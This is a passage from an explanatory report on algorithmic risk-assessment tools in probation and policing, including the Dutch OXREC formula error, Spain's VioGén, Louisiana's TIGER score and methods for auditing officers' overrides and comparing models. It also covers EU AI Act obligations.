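The Inspectorate told the services about its first findings in July 2025. The services corrected the swap that autumn, according to the Dutch justice ministry's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The response does not say whether they also changed the six-month rule. If they didn't, people who had spent a short time in custody would have started to get the wrong formula. The services promised to check all of the software before using OXREC again.

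The services stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out and about seven months after the first warning. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), written answers to a member of parliament, the junior justice minister Van Bruggen said the services needed time to agree new working methods because so many officers used OXREC. That may be true, but during those months officers still received forecasts from a tool their managers knew was faulty.

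Officers now rate people without OXREC, and a colleague may check the result. This should catch some careless ratings, though two officers with the same training can easily make the same mistake. The services want to bring OXREC back once they have repaired it. By mid-February 2026, the Algorithm Register listed it as "in development", with researchers repeating the Dutch validation. The ministry also promised to examine whether the neighbourhood score and income lead to indirect discrimination, and to report to parliament on progress in the autumn.

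Van Bruggen also told parliament that nobody could now establish whether the faults had led officers to give different advice, because their judgment could not be reconstructed. That is right for a single case, but the services could run the stored answers through the correct formula to find out which forecasts were wrong and by how much. This would replace the simulation's 21 percent with a count of real people.

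When the software showed child-welfare workers in Allegheny County a wrong score, they often decided as if they had seen the correct one. Dutch records could show whether officers did the same when they overrode forecasts. If so, officers would have raised forecasts that were too low more often than similar forecasts that were nearly right. The Dutch tool is used more than 40,000 times a year, so the comparison would be far larger than the American one. Neither the ministry's response nor Van Bruggen's answers mention such a study.

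The Inspectorate also looked at three tools that the services use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Their software had no calculation errors, but officers have to do some of the calculation themselves. The main tool, the STATIC-99R, gives a risk category, which officers should move down or up one level if a second tool gives a low or high result. Officers also see categories without percentages, and "high" on the STATIC-99R starts at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending, compared with 30 percent for violence and 50 percent for any offence on OXREC. An officer could disagree with a label just because it means something different on another tool.

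A swapped formula does the same harm whether OXREC counts as AI or as statistics, but lawyers still disagree about which rules apply to it. The Inspectorate considers it a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act, which would bring strict requirements for accuracy and human oversight from August 2030. The probation services disagree. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find the Inspectorate's reasoning convincing at first sight, but point out that OXREC uses a statistical method from the 1970s and that the Act was meant to regulate artificial intelligence, not statistics.

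### A murder after a medium-risk rating

The OXREC inspection started with a tool and covered everyone whose risk it might forecast wrongly, including people whose forecasts were too high. Most case reviews, by contrast, follow a crime. In England and Wales, when someone under probation supervision commits a serious further offence, a review examines how staff had handled the case.

Jordan McSweeney murdered Zara Aleena in London in June 2022, nine days after his release from prison. He had 28 previous convictions and a history of violence against women. Probation staff had rated him as medium risk. HM Inspectorate of Probation reviewed the case and concluded that the rating was wrong, according to The Justice Gap's *Serious probation failings led to the Zara Aleena murder, says watchdog*.

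The rating was for the risk of serious harm, which staff in England and Wales decide by judgment, though they can also consult statistical scores. The prison and probation services already had the information, whereas in Philadelphia the records belonged to another county. The inspectors found that staff had looked at McSweeney's behaviour in custody and in the community separately, so the rating never reflected the whole pattern. They also concluded that if staff had rated him as high risk, they would have acted more urgently to return him to prison when he missed appointments.

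A review like this can trace a fact from file to file and show where it was lost, which agency statistics rarely can. If a prison's report of violence never reached the officer who set the rating, the same failure could happen again, and it is worth fixing whether or not it caused this murder.

The review cannot show how dangerous the overlooked fact usually is, because it *selects on the outcome*. McSweeney's case was reviewed only because he had killed someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people are rated medium risk and that staff have overlooked a history of violence in 1,000 of them. Ten of the 10,000 commit a grave crime, including six of the 1,000. Reviewers who study those ten cases will find the oversight in six and may reasonably conclude that it is a serious warning sign. The 1,000 are indeed about 13 times as likely as the other 9,000 to commit such a crime. But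 994 of the 1,000 do not commit one, and reviewers never see their files.

If an agency moved all 1,000 people to high risk, it would be watching 994 of them closely for a crime they were not going to commit. That might still be worth it if close supervision prevented some of the six crimes, but the reviews cannot show whether it would. They also never include people who committed no crime after their officer overlooked the same history, or people whose officer noticed it and supervised them closely for no benefit.

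Hindsight distorts case reviews. Once reviewers know that a man has killed someone, his old convictions look like obvious warnings, and a decision that seemed reasonable at the time can look careless. Officers know this, which is one reason they fear blame, and that fear leads them to raise the tool's forecasts.

Combining many reviews does not remove the bias in how cases are selected for review. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) introduces an analysis of the Dutch Inspectorate's incident investigations from 2012 to 2024, most of which concerned deaths or events with a large effect on society. Such an analysis can show that the same failure repeatedly preceded serious incidents. To find out how often that failure occurs when none follows, the Inspectorate would also need a random sample of cases without serious incidents.

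### VioGén in Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions about the abuse, the man and the woman's circumstances, and the software calculates the risk of further violence. The risk level, which until recently ranged from negligible to extreme, determines how much protection the police give the woman.

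Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers could raise the software's risk level but not lower it, and that they kept it unchanged in about 95 percent of cases. The New York Times gave the same figure in 2024. An officer could therefore raise the level on learning that the man had bought a gun, but could not lower it on learning that he had moved abroad. Even if each increase was justified, the levels as a whole would end up too high, as with Philadelphia's search for old sexual offences.

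The 95 percent figure means that protection depends heavily on the questionnaire. If a frightened woman leaves something out of her account, the software can't allow for it, and the officer may not know about it either. The figure does not show whether officers trust the system too much. They enter the answers themselves, so they can influence the result without overriding it, and they will often agree with the software because the case is clear.

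According to The New York Times, at least 247 women had been killed by a partner or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the system had put 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. To judge from this whether VioGén misses the most dangerous men, we also need to know what share of all the women assessed were at those two levels. If it was 85 percent, those women would account for only 56 percent of the deaths, and a woman at a higher level would have been more than four times as likely to be killed, even with extra police protection. The system would then be ranking women's risk fairly well, even though it gave a low rating to more than half of those who died.

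The newspaper also reported that police had assessed about 814,000 women, so roughly three in every 10,000 were later killed. No questionnaire could identify so few people without also flagging a great many others. Some of the 55 assessments may well have missed something that an officer should have noticed, but to find out which omissions mattered, reviewers would have to compare these women with others at the same risk level who survived.

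In 2025 Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which abolished the negligible level, so every woman in the system now counts as at least low risk. Women whom the old version would have rated negligible risk now get more protection, but the change applies to all of them equally and gives the police no new information about any particular man.

### Louisiana's TIGER score

In Louisiana, staff cannot correct a risk level in either direction. The state's prisons use a score called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Gain Enhanced Reentry. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners it rates as low risk can apply for parole. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old prisoner who was nearly blind and used a wheelchair. TIGER rated him as moderate risk, so he lost his chance of a parole hearing.

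The score relies on facts from before a person's imprisonment, such as criminal record, age at first arrest and work history. Alexander could not improve it by behaving well or taking courses in prison, and it did not account for his failing sight. Near-blindness is similar to the broken leg in Meehl's example. It is easy to verify, too rare for a model to learn much from, and likely to prevent many kinds of crime. Because of a change in the law, his case does not go to a parole board, which could have considered his sight but might still have refused him.

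Philadelphia's leaders also banned discretionary overrides, and much of the evidence on overrides supports the ban. But a prisoner whom TIGER wrongly rates as moderate risk can lose years of freedom, whereas a man whom Philadelphia's model wrongly placed at high risk had to visit an office every week. Louisiana could adopt a policy override, as Philadelphia did, for a class of cases such as prisoners who are seriously ill or disabled. The parole board could then hear their cases, and staff would still have no general power to change scores.

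## How to review a live tool and decide what to change

Few people would dispute that near-blindness makes a man less able to rob someone, so a rule for prisoners like Alexander needs little research. Most external information is harder to judge. To decide what to do about convictions in other counties, for example, an agency has to know how many people have them and how often those people reoffend compared with others who have the same forecast. It can find out by reviewing the tool in a fixed order. The review starts with the software, because it is pointless to study why officers disagree with a forecast if the program calculated it wrongly.

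### Checking the software and the data

A reviewer can take a few hundred real cases, look up each person's details in the original records and recalculate the forecasts in a separate program. The trees in a random forest do not change once built, so the same details must always produce the same votes. Even one case with a different vote count means something is wrong. The sample should include people from every group that the software treats differently. In the Netherlands, where the OXREC software applied its two formulas to the wrong groups, this check would have exposed the fault within a few cases.

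Missing data can be harder to spot than a wrong formula, because a model may treat an empty record as a sign of low risk. In Philadelphia, according to Barnes and Hyatt, the software entered 100 as the age at first juvenile charge for anyone with no juvenile record. If the link to the juvenile database failed and the software treated the empty reply as a clean record, it would enter 100 for everyone, and some forecasts would fall without any error message. An agency could catch this by comparing the share of new cases with that value each week to the share in the data used to build the model.

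An agency that buys a tool should also test its accuracy on local cases. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that vendors usually develop models in one setting and sell them for use in another, so the vendors' accuracy figures may not hold there. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

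### Recording each disagreement

Whenever an officer disagrees with a forecast, the agency should record the original forecast, the level the officer wanted, the fact behind the objection, where the officer found it and the final supervision level. It should also save the model's version and the person's predictors as they stood that day, because databases change and the predictors may be impossible to reconstruct later. A reviewer can check an entry such as "Robbery conviction in the next county, 2014, from the state court database". An entry such as "Seems dangerous" is still worth keeping even though it can't be verified, because a reviewer can count how many of the people described that way later offended.

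The override form needs a separate box for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a victim's fear, or a reviewer will count those overrides as failed predictions. The agency should also record how often officers saw each person, since this may differ from the official supervision level.

An agency that bans discretionary overrides should record objections too, which would give it better evidence than overrides do. When an officer objects and nothing changes, the person stays at the supervision level set by the forecast. If people whose forecasts drew objections then offend more often than others with the same forecast, the officers had noticed something that the forecast missed, and a change in supervision level cannot explain the difference. Philadelphia's department was in a good position to do this because it banned discretionary overrides. An officer might still watch such a person more closely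 without telling anyone, which is another reason to count contacts.

### Searching a random sample

A log of disagreements covers only the people whom somebody worried about. Staff cannot tell from it how many others have the same kind of conviction, and searching only for bad news pushes the forecasts too high overall. Staff therefore need to search the same external records for a random sample of everyone, at every risk level, including people whose forecasts nobody disputed. The searchers should not know who reoffended, because they might look harder in those files. Staff should sample people rather than cases, because otherwise they could count the same man's old conviction three times.

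Convictions have dates, so an agency can save time by using old cases. It can take people who started supervision three years ago, search for their convictions from before that date, and compare them with outcomes it already knows. The search would miss any convictions sealed since then. This method doesn't work for an officer's impression of someone unless the officer wrote it down at the time.

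With new cases, the agency has to decide in advance what to do about the convictions it finds. If it tells officers and they watch those people more closely, the study will measure the conviction and the extra supervision together. But saying nothing about a recent rape conviction would be hard to defend. One compromise is to tell officers about anything that existing rules require them to act on, which in Philadelphia meant sexual offending, and to analyse those people separately.

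### How many people, and how long to wait

In Philadelphia's 2001 cases, 5 percent of the low-risk group and 11 percent of the moderate-risk group went on to commit a serious offence. Suppose an agency wants to know whether low-risk people with an outside conviction really belong in the moderate group. It needs enough people to tell a rate of 11 percent from a rate of 5 percent. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

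n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the conviction makes no difference, the study will wrongly find one 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80 percent, so if the true rates are 5 and 11 percent, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0036, or about 320 people in each group.

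Finding 320 people with a conviction takes many more searches than that. If one low-risk person in ten has a conviction, staff must search about 3,200 files, or somewhat fewer because the comparison group would be so large. If only one in 100 has one, they must search 32,000, more than the 25,335 new cases Philadelphia's department had in all of 2007. For a fact that rare, an agency would have to combine its records with other agencies' or rely on judgment.

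Smaller differences also take far more people to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 5 percent from one of 8 percent takes about 1,050 people in each group, and distinguishing 5 from 6 percent takes about 8,100. In the federal records, the rates for low-risk people with and without discretionary overrides were 7.4 and about 6.5 percent. Detecting a gap that small would take about 12,500 people in each group, so a county department could probably never tell whether its officers were right by such a small margin. It has little need to, because a difference of one point would not justify moving anyone to another level.

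The agency then has to wait two years after the last person joins the study, plus some months for the police and courts to record any charges. A reviewer who stops early will count some people as safe when they are about to offend. Even two years is partly arbitrary. In the 2001 data, 21 percent of the high-risk group had committed a serious offence two years after the start of their cases, and nearly 45 percent had by eight years, so many of the people counted as false positives at two years offended later. The agency should still choose the period before it sees the results, because with eight years of data, either side of an argument could pick a date that suited it.

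When counting offenses, a reviewer needs to know how long each person was free. Barnes and Hyatt mention that slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day. A man who spends 20 of the 24 months in jail has only four months in which he could commit a robbery outside.

### Testing whether a fact adds to the forecast

Once the outcomes are known, the reviewer compares people who have the conviction with people who do not but have the same forecast. The category alone is too broad for this, but a regression can use each person's probability or share of the votes:

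log odds of a serious offence = a + b × score + c × fact

The score is the model's output, and the fact is 1 for people with the conviction and 0 for everyone else. If c is close to zero, the forecast already reflects the conviction. If c is clearly above zero, the conviction adds information. The agency still has to convert the result into a rate and check whether that rate would put people above the threshold for the next supervision level.

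A reviewer who tests 20 facts that make no difference can expect about one to look significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The reviewer can reduce this risk by choosing a few facts in advance, starting with those officers mention most, and by retesting any surprising result on a new sample.

### Testing whether staff know more than the tool

Officers may be responding to something that nobody has thought to record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test for this without knowing what the extra information is. The test pairs people whose predictors are identical or nearly identical. A computer then swaps the expert's two decisions in a random half of the pairs, counts the errors, and repeats the process many times. If the expert used only the predictors, the real decisions should be no more accurate than the swapped ones, so if they are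 more accurate than nearly all of the swapped versions, the expert must know something that the predictors don't capture.

They tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine facts was available for comparison. The doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients, although only about 42 percent turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time. It would have caught 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 percent for the doctors.

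Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have caused more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in only two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, usually because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or because both patients had the same outcome. The doctors may have been asking about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

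A swap never changes how many patients the doctors admit, so they could not pass the test by being cautious. That makes the test useful for overrides, where it is hard to tell whether an officer is being cautious or knows something extra. A reviewer could pair people who had the same forecast, using only pairs in which an officer raised one person's level and exactly one person reoffended. Suppose there are 40 such pairs. If officers know nothing extra, the person whose level they raised should be the one who reoffended in about 20 pairs. The probability of that happening in 30 or more pairs by chance is about one in 1,000.

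If officers pass the test, it is better to find out what they know and put it into the model than to have them override more often. The doctors passed while making more mistakes than a simple cut-off, and federal probation officers also seem to have noticed something real but given it far too much weight. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that an organisation should ask whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm it could realistically use, rather than which of the two is more accurate on average.

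When a model has many predictors, few pairs of people will match on all of them, so a reviewer may have to pair people by score. This tests only whether officers' judgments add predictive information to the score. They might do so only because the model uses its own predictors badly, and a better model built from the same data would then fix the problem.

### When the decision changes the outcome

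The test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome, which is a serious weakness for probation, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. If an officer raises a man's level and the extra supervision keeps him out of trouble, the pair counts against the officer.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to decisions meant to change the outcome. It studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students who might drop out and advisers decided how to help them. An adviser's action counted as expert only if it improved the student's results, relied on information the algorithm did not have, and worked better for that student because of that information. In one case, a student could not walk far for medical reasons, so the adviser made a timetable with classrooms close together.

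They proved that no amount of data on predictors, decisions and outcomes can establish all of this. If decisions and outcomes are related among people who look the same to the algorithm, the expert may have known something the algorithm didn't, the decision may have changed the outcome, or both. The figures can be identical in each case. Help can even look harmful when advisers give it to students who are already likely to do badly, and close supervision can look harmful for the same reason.

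Finding no relationship is not conclusive either, because the expert's knowledge and the effect of the decision could nearly cancel out, which in a sample of ordinary size looks the same as no effect. Schechtman and colleagues' assumption rules out only exact cancellation, which would be a rare coincidence. Near-cancellation is possible in the federal override records.

The advisers' notes helped fill the gap. Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and wrote comments on many of them. Five kinds of help passed the statistical test, and the comments showed that advisers considered students' money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly well targeted, though notes can show only what an adviser was thinking, not whether the help worked. An agency that requires officers to record their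 reasons could do at least this much analysis. To learn whether its supervision works, it has to assign some of it at random.

### Rebuilding a model from supervised cases

The supervision effect causes a different problem when an agency rebuilds its model with newer data. Liu and colleagues argue that a forecasting system is an intervention, because it changes decisions and therefore the outcomes used to train later models.

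In an invented example, 1,000 men have the same record, and 20 percent of them would commit a serious offence under light supervision, compared with 10 percent under close supervision. This effect of close supervision is larger than any that the Philadelphia trials found. The first model is trained on old cases under light supervision. It forecasts 20 percent, so the agency supervises the men closely, and 100 of them offend instead of 200. A new model trained on those results forecasts 10 percent for men like them, so the agency moves the next 1,000 to light supervision, and 200 offend. The new forecast was accurate for men under close supervision, but the agency assumed it would also hold under light supervision.

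In Philadelphia's trial of intensive supervision, the increase in jail stays was much clearer than any change in new charges, so time in jail may distort forecasts more than extra offending recorded because of closer supervision. Men in jail have few chances to commit new offences in the city, so a model that doesn't account for jail time will underestimate their risk. Any extra recorded offending would raise the forecasts instead.

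Model C mostly avoided the problem because its cases began between 2002 and 2007, before the tool went live in March 2009. Only people who started after March 2007 were still in their two-year period then. A model built from later cases would lack this protection. Adding the supervision level as a predictor would help a little, but officers and judges choose that level partly for reasons not in the data.

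### Assigning supervision by chance near a threshold

An agency can get cleaner data by randomly assigning people near the cutoff between low and moderate supervision to one of the two levels. Their forecast risk is almost the same, so there is little reason to insist on either level. Any later difference between the two groups is then the effect of supervision. The people on low supervision also show what happens without closer supervision, which is what a new model must be trained to predict.

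Only a fairly large agency could do this, because detecting a fall in serious offending from 11 to 8 percent would require about 1,500 people in each group. The results would also apply only to people near the line, so they would not show what happens when an officer moves someone from low to high risk. Philadelphia's trials included a wider range of people because they drew from everyone with a given forecast.

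An agency could also grant a random half of officers' requests to raise someone's level, leaving out cases where granting or refusing would plainly be unsafe. People whose officers were refused would stay on the same supervision as similar people whose officers made no request, so comparing these groups would show whether officers can recognise risk. Comparing the granted requests with the refused ones would show whether closer supervision helps the people officers choose. Ordinary records mix these two things together. The agency's leaders would have to be ready to explain a refused request that was followed by a murder, although under a complete ban on discretionary overrides they would have refused every request.

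### Comparing an old model with a new one

An agency that changes its model will want to know whether the new version is better. Barnes and Hyatt ran all three of Philadelphia's live models on the 2001 cases.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases forecast as high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Serious offenders forecast as high risk | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| High-risk forecasts that proved right | 22.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
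| All forecasts that proved right | 60.5% | 60.0% | 57.8% |

Model C caught a larger share of serious offenders, but its forecasts were right less often. Neither figure shows which model was better at distinguishing serious offenders from other people, because the department also changed the cost ratio. Any model will catch more serious offenders if its builders set it to classify more people as high risk.

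Going by the percentages, Model C put about 440 more cases at high risk than Model A did. It caught about 68 more serious offenders but produced about 370 more false positives, or 5.5 for each additional offender. The department's leaders had settled on an overall ratio of 2.6, so they might not have thought the change from Model A to Model C worthwhile if they had seen these figures separately. About 15 percent of the additional cases led to a serious offence, well above the average of 8.9 percent for all cases, so Model C was not just adding people at random. However, Model A might have done equally well if it had been allowed to put another 440 cases at high risk.

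The comparison could also have tested the juvenile records that the department had sought after officers complained, but it didn't. Model B, the first to use them, caught more of the serious offenders than Model A, but it also classified more people as high risk, so these figures don't show whether the records helped.

A fair comparison would use the same number of people from each model. Model C classified 2,253 people as high risk, so a reviewer could take the 2,253 cases with the most high-risk votes from each model and count the serious offenders in each group. To test the effect of the juvenile records alone, the reviewer would build two models from the same cases with the same cost ratio, one with those records and one without.

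Overall accuracy is a poor measure. Calling everybody in the 2001 data low risk would have been right 63.2 percent of the time, more often than any of the three models, but it would have missed every serious offender.

### What an override rate can show

Proper tests take years, but an agency can count its overrides at any time, so managers often use the override rate as a quick check. The practitioner's guide to COMPAS says to expect staff to disagree with the tool in roughly 10 percent of cases. American guidance on screening young people for detention treats frequent overrides as a warning that the tool, or the way staff use it, needs attention. These benchmarks are only rules of thumb.

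The right override rate depends on how many people have a fact the model lacks that is important enough to change their risk level. In the worked example from Philadelphia, 887 of the 15,088 cases were low-risk people with an outside conviction, and their rate of serious offending was closer to the moderate group's. Moving all of them to moderate would override 5.9 percent of forecasts for that fact alone. If the department added outside convictions to the model, the right rate might fall almost to zero the next day, even with the same officers and the same people under supervision.

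An override rate of 30 percent could mean that a data feed has broken and officers are correcting the results, or that a murder in the news has frightened them. A rate of 2 percent could mean that the tool is accurate, that officers have given up objecting, or that they are changing the answers on the form instead. Two offices could each override 10 percent of forecasts, one because staff had checked people's convictions and the other because staff had a bad feeling about them. Reviewers can tell which office is improving on the tool only by looking at the outcomes.

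The override rate is useful mainly for showing where to look. If overrides for one group double in the month after a software update, someone should check the update. If one office overrides three times as often as another with similar cases, a reviewer should read the reasons its staff gave. Upward and downward overrides need separate counts, because a 10 percent total doesn't show how many went each way. Figures for individual officers are mostly noise. In an agency with a 10 percent rate, an officer with 100 cases could easily have between 4 and 16 overrides by chance.

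### Choosing what to change

| What the review finds | What to do | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a wrong or missing value for a predictor it already uses | Repair the record link and recalculate the affected forecasts | Whether the same errors were in the data behind the model |
| A common fact predicts offending among people with the same forecast | Add a predictor | Whether the software can get the fact in time, for everyone |
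| A fact matters a great deal but is rare or slow to look up | Write a narrow rule | Whether the rule can also lower a level |
| People with overrides offend no more than others with the same forecast | Restrict overrides | Whether closer supervision could explain the result |
| Officers cite facts the tool already counts, or score the same person differently | Retrain staff | Whether the form's questions are clear |
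| Errors affect many people and nobody can correct them quickly | Suspend the tool | What staff will use instead |

Several of these may apply at once. If Philadelphia's department had found that convictions outside the city roughly tripled the risk among people rated low risk, the best remedy would have been a predictor drawn from statewide records. Until the software could query those records, a rule could have moved people from low to moderate if a search found certain convictions. Such a rule would be easier to test than officers' separate decisions. The department would also have had to decide whether offences outside the city count as outcomes.

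If the results allow it, an agency should restrict particular types of override rather than restrict them all. Overrides that cite drug use may not improve the forecasts, while those that cite a recorded threat to a victim may improve them a good deal. Retraining is worth trying when officers override the tool because they misunderstand it, but it will do little when they do so because they fear blame.

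If an agency suspends a tool, staff still have to make decisions another way, and those decisions will also contain errors. Liu and colleagues borrow the term *bureaucratic counterfactual* for what an organisation would do without its model, such as following fixed priority rules or relying on officers' judgment. A tool with a modest, known error may still be better than these alternatives. The case for suspension is stronger when nobody knows how large the errors are, or when the forecast can keep someone in prison.

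### What the law requires

In the United States, state and local rules largely determine a county probation department's duties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) has a chapter on risk assessment and ends with measures to take after a system goes live. It also describes a White House memorandum that required federal agencies to arrange independent evaluations and ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. The department wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so agencies should read it as advice, not current law.

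The European Union's AI Act bans forecasts of individual crime that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page dates the ban to February 2025. Many other risk tools will count as high-risk systems, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes law enforcement and the administration of justice.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for systems on that list until 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An agency that rebuilds an old model in 2028 could therefore have to comply two years earlier.

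Once the duties apply, an agency must monitor how the system works, manage the data it enters and assign competent people to oversee it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. It must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them, which would give someone like Darnell Gates a chance to point out information missing from a forecast. A complete ban on overrides might conflict with the duty of human oversight.

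The agency must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short for the review described here. If it deleted them after six months, it would lose the original forecasts 18 months before it could check them against a two-year outcome. Before the tool goes live, the agency needs to settle how long it may lawfully keep the logs.
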